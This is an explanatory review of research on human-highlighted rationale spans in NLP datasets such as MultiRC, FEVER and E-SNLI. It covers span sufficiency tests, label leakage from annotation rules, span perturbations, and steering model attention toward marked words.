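In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan ran a similar test with BERT on three of the datasets. These are the results for a model trained only on full texts.

| Dataset | Correct from the full text | Correct from the span alone |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

BERT did better on MultiRC when given only the highlighted spans than when given the full passage, even without training on the spans. The spans in MultiRC are whole sentences, so they still read fairly normally, and the rest of the passage seems to have led the model to wrong answers.

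Carton, Kanoria and Tan also looked separately at the 26% of MultiRC examples that BERT got wrong from the span. Given the full text, it got 27% of those right. Together with the overall accuracies, this gives a breakdown of all the examples:

| | Right from the span | Wrong from the span |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the full text | 61% | 7% |
| Wrong from the full text | 13% | 19% |

Because MultiRC has only two labels, BERT must have changed its prediction on about 20% of the examples. Every change lowers sufficiency, but nearly two thirds of them corrected a mistake. Random disturbance is an unlikely cause, because if a model is right 68% of the time, random changes would mostly affect correct answers and lower its accuracy.

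The paper describes the spans behind the 26% as having a "sabotaging effect", since they reduce accuracy from 27% to 0%. Accuracy on these spans had to be 0%, because the researchers selected them for leading to a wrong answer. Accuracy on the remaining spans is 100% for the same reason. The effect looks milder as a share of all examples. The span turned a right answer into a wrong one in 7% of them, and BERT failed on another 19% whichever text it was given.

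The researchers then trained BERT on a mixture of full texts and spans. Given only the spans, it still got more than 20% of the MultiRC examples wrong, so unfamiliar input can explain only a small part of the original 26% error rate. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to the model rather than the spans, since people who read MultiRC spans in a study by Jain and colleagues answered 87% correctly.

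The mixed training did remove one artefact. Before it, replacing the unmarked words with placeholders made BERT less accurate on all three datasets than it was on full texts. On MultiRC, deleting the same words made it more accurate. The marked words were identical in both cases, so the placeholders must have caused the difference. After mixed training, the two methods gave about the same accuracy.

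### Label leakage

On E-SNLI, mixed training raised span-only accuracy from 73.9% to nearly 100%, above the 89.7% that ordinary BERT reached with both complete sentences. This looks like strong evidence that the spans were already sufficient and that BERT had scored lower on them only because it had not been trained on fragments.

Every word in a span is also in the full text, so the span adds only information about which words the annotator chose. That choice can help legitimately by removing distracting text, as it seems to on MultiRC. It can also reveal the label if the annotator knew it when choosing, as E-SNLI annotators did.

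E-SNLI's instructions make it easy for a model to infer labels from where the marked words are. Annotators could not mark anything in the first sentence of a neutral pair, but had to mark at least one word there for the other two labels. Suppose a model saw only the marked words, each replaced with "x". It could label a pair neutral whenever the first sentence had no "x", and otherwise guess between the other two labels. If the three labels are equally common and annotators followed the rule, it would get all the neutral pairs and half of the others right, for an accuracy of 67%. The number of marked words would help it further, since annotators marked far more of the text in entailment pairs than in neutral ones.

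This kind of leakage makes the spans look sufficient when they aren't. Nobody can tell from "mother" and "daughter" alone that a pair of sentences is neutral, but a model trained on spans can, because both words come from the second sentence. Carton, Kanoria and Tan suspect that the near-perfect score reflects the different marking rules for each label.

Researchers could measure the leak by training a model on the "x" version, then correct for it by subtracting that model's accuracy from the accuracy of a model trained on the real spans. MultiRC should not need this correction because its annotators marked sentences for each question rather than for each proposed answer, so true and false answers to the same question come with the same span.

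### Adding and dropping words

Carton, Kanoria and Tan also altered the spans to find out which kinds of annotation error matter most. In separate tests, they dropped a random share of the marked words, added unmarked words from the same text (up to a given share of the span's length), and swapped marked words for unmarked ones. For a 50-word span, a 40% drop leaves 30 words, while a 40% addition keeps all 50 and adds 20 unmarked ones.

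On MultiRC, ordinary BERT did better with the marked spans than with the full text until about 40% of the marked words were removed. Adding the same number of unmarked words did much less harm. Omissions were also the more harmful error on FEVER and E-SNLI, and it took fewer of them to bring accuracy below the full-text level. Even among the FEVER spans that had originally led to the right answer, removing about 10% of the words was enough. On E-SNLI the equivalent figure was about 3%.

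Dropping words from the evidence does more damage than adding words, partly because the two have different limits. Adding words eventually restores the full text, on which BERT is right 68% of the time on MultiRC, while dropping them eventually leaves no evidence. A missing word may also be the one that the others depend on, whereas a random extra word is usually harmless and may even restore some grammar. This suggests that annotators who mark too much do less damage than those who mark too little.

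After mixed training, the result reverses for E-SNLI, where adding words now hurts more than dropping them. Dropping words is still worse on MultiRC and FEVER. Leakage would explain the reversal. If the model has learned that an empty first sentence means "neutral", adding one word there removes the signal, while dropping a few words from the second sentence leaves it intact. The paper does not offer this explanation, but it is hard to see why extra words from the same two sentences would otherwise do so much harm.

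### Training a model to find the spans

In real use, no annotator marks each new text, so a model that needs spans has to find them itself. Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained a pair of BERT models for this. They based the pair on the two networks of Lei and colleagues, but trained the first model to select the words that people had marked.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Pair trained on human spans | Best modified pair |
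|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The basic pair was less accurate than ordinary BERT on two datasets. The best modified pairs did better than ordinary BERT on every dataset, but the gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. The researchers chose each of these pairs from 36 or 72 variants, which may make the results look somewhat better than they are.

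One useful modification penalised the first model more for missing a marked word than for selecting an unmarked one, which is consistent with the tests on damaged spans. On MultiRC, the basic pair found 53% of the marked words and the best pair 78%. Another modification labelled words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. The three best pairs all used it, which meant their second model could still read the entire text, so their success does not show that the selected words were enough.

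A fourth idea was to learn only from spans that had let the model predict the correct label. This made no significant difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because too few spans remained.

In one FEVER example, the human-highlighted span is incomplete and the model's prediction is also wrong. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The article says that the two companies financed films together and that Legendary has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The annotator left out the part about Wanda, and the claim is hard to refute without it. The best pair selected that part but still predicted that the article supports the claim.

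### Steering a model that still sees the full text

Other researchers use the spans only during training, to steer a model toward the marked words in the full text. Since the model gets no spans at test time, the pattern of highlighting cannot leak the label. The usual method keeps the penalty for wrong labels and adds one for differences between the model's attention to each word and the annotator's highlighting.

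*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) reported an early success on the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues. Training a network's sentence weights on human spans raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three of the 200 test reviews. The effect on explanations was clearer. Crowdworkers compared the three sentences that each network weighted most heavily, and preferred those of the span-trained network for 43% of reviews and those of the other for 20%. But they saw only correctly classified reviews. When both networks were wrong, the span-trained one tended to give the most weight to sentences that supported the mistake, while the other more often favoured sentences that supported the correct label. Strout and colleagues warn that they had too few such cases to be sure.

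Kamp and colleagues tested steering much more widely, with four models on 14 versions of their tasks. Average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as many as one would expect if steering had no effect. It rose consistently across repeated runs in only ten, five of them with BERT and none with GPT-Neo. In argument detection, BERT gained most on topics absent from its training data, where its F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Human spans may help most in such cases because they mark the wording of an argument instead of the vocabulary of a topic.

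They also expected more sufficient spans to be more useful for steering. Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was in the expected direction but far from significant, and for the other models it was weak or absent. A failure to improve is hard to interpret because, as Kamp and colleagues point out, the model may already have been using the marked words, or steering may have pulled it away from shortcuts that had been raising its score.

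### Whether steering changes what the model uses

The model might also satisfy the second penalty without relying on the marked words at all. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this by training a model to change one measure of its reliance on words, then checking other measures that the training did not target. They trained a version of RoBERTa on the SST snippets and tested it on other reviews as well, averaging the results over 15 runs.

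In the table, "light steering" acts on attention in the network's last layer, which Kamp and colleagues also steered. "Strict steering" acts on a measure that combines attention across all layers, and forces it to match the spans closely. DecompX is a separate method that traces how each word contributes to the prediction. The first two rows give the match with the SST spans on a scale up to 100.

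| | No steering | Light steering | Strict steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Match of DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1, SST snippets | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, full film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| F1, Yelp reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

Light steering made the model's attention match the human highlights far more closely but hardly changed the DecompX attributions. The penalty did not apply to the lower layers, so the network could keep using unmarked words there. The lightly steered model still did slightly better on the unfamiliar reviews, partly because fewer of its training runs turned out badly. Strict steering made the model rely more on the marked words, but its accuracy fell on every set of reviews.

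The drop fits Carton and colleagues' finding that SST spans were no better than full texts, even for a model trained on the spans. If the unmarked words contain some of the evidence, a model that has to ignore them will make more mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues tested only sentiment, with spans generated by a program, so strict steering might do better with spans that people marked and checked.

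### Whether the spans have to be the right ones

Steering can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to what people marked. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) showed this for models that answer questions about photos, in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They used a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a model that has only memorised those from training does badly.

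Shrestha and colleagues tested two steering methods. HINT uses the regions that people sharpened in Das and colleagues' experiment, and SCR uses regions that match people's written explanations. Shrestha and colleagues then replaced these regions with the ones people considered least relevant, or with random ones.

| Regions used for steering | Test accuracy with HINT | Test accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
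| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Steering toward the wrong regions helped just as much. All the steered models fitted their training data less well than the original, which probably made them rely less on the common answers. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the regions with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, toward zero. Applying the penalty to 1% of the data gave an accuracy of 48.9%. On a dataset where the common answers stayed the same, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

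Training on human-highlighted regions did have some effect on which regions influenced the models' answers. With HINT, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30% of the correct answers, a higher share than with irrelevant or random regions. But this made no difference to accuracy.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions lack the relevant visual information, so steering a model toward the right regions has little chance to help. In another photo dataset, a common method for locating the relevant objects selected an average of 5.4 per question, when only about 2.6 were relevant. If the "human" regions are that noisy, they differ less from random ones than their name suggests. Better regions might still work, but the original gains are still not evidence that people had marked the right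 places.

The same control would be useful for text. Kamp and colleagues compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so we can't tell from their results whether the same number of random words would have helped BERT as much.

### When explanations can help at all

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) studied that question with an artificial task. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. A code at the start of the list indicates which two numbers to compare, and the pair varies between examples. The explanation states what the code means.

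With 5,000 training examples and 500 codes, RoBERTa reached about 62% accuracy without explanations. When it could look up explanations from earlier examples with the same code, its accuracy exceeded 98%. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised accuracy to 87%. Explanations can improve accuracy far more than extra data when they supply something the model cannot easily infer.

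The form of the explanation mattered. When Hase and Bansal gave the model only the two numbers it had to count, which is close to highlighting the relevant words, accuracy stayed at about 75%. The model treated them as two more numbers at the end of the list, where a person would have understood them as an instruction. Steering avoids this problem by building the meaning of the highlight into the penalty, although the model may satisfy the penalty in the wrong way.

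On three real datasets, looking up written explanations brought no significant improvement. With all of E-SNLI's training data, accuracy was 91.4% with explanations and 91.1% without. Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of six conditions must have failed. The first is that the explanation gives the model information it could not infer equally well from the text. The others concern whether the model can find explanations relevant to a new example and learn to interpret them. A highlight of "horrendous" may fail the first condition, since a pretrained model already associates the word with bad reviews. The span would then be useless for training even if it were a perfect reason for the label.

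### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work with larger models mostly uses human feedback that is richer than highlights alone. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and gave their reasons. The model rewrote the passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the previous one. Human judges rated the result at 1634 on the Elo scale, compared with 1465 for training on ordinary choices between two answers. Marking passages and giving reasons took annotators just 9% longer than only choosing between answers.

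The annotators agreed little on exactly which passages to mark. The researchers do not see this as a failure, because annotators did not have to mark every fault and might well have accepted one another's marks. So spans can be useful for training even when they are incomplete. But the gain may come as much from the reasons and the rewriting as from the choice of passage, and no model in the comparison was trained on rewrites of randomly chosen passages.

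*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that training on written explanations can beat training on labels alone. The successful method calculated separate losses for the label and the explanation, and worked best when it weighted them equally. Written explanations can state a missing step of reasoning, which highlights cannot, so this result does not carry over directly to highlights.

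Researchers also continue to steer models' attention in hate speech detection. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) compares steering it toward words that express a moral judgement with steering it toward words marked as hateful, the approach of *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. The moral version raised the overlap with human spans by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the findings of Ferreira and colleagues, closer overlap does not establish that the model bases its decisions on those words.

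### What success and failure imply

If training a model on the spans closes the gap, that is evidence that annotators didn't mark the wrong words, unless the pattern of marking leaks the label or the marked words are only a convincing substitute for the real reason. Failure to close the gap is harder to interpret, because the spans may be incomplete, the instructions may have asked annotators for too little, or the model may be too weak.

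MultiRC most clearly supports the view that models decide on different grounds. The same BERT, with no further training, corrected many of its mistakes once the unmarked sentences were removed, so it could use the evidence, but the other text had interfered. E-SNLI fits the view that annotators were answering a different question, since its marking rules can explain both the missing context that hurt the ordinary model and the leak that helped the trained one. The best support for the view that the test misleads is that the placeholders' harmful effect disappeared with training.

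Steering provides weaker evidence whether or not it improves the model. A model that doesn't improve may never have relied on the marked words, and if it does improve, steering it toward random words might have helped just as much.
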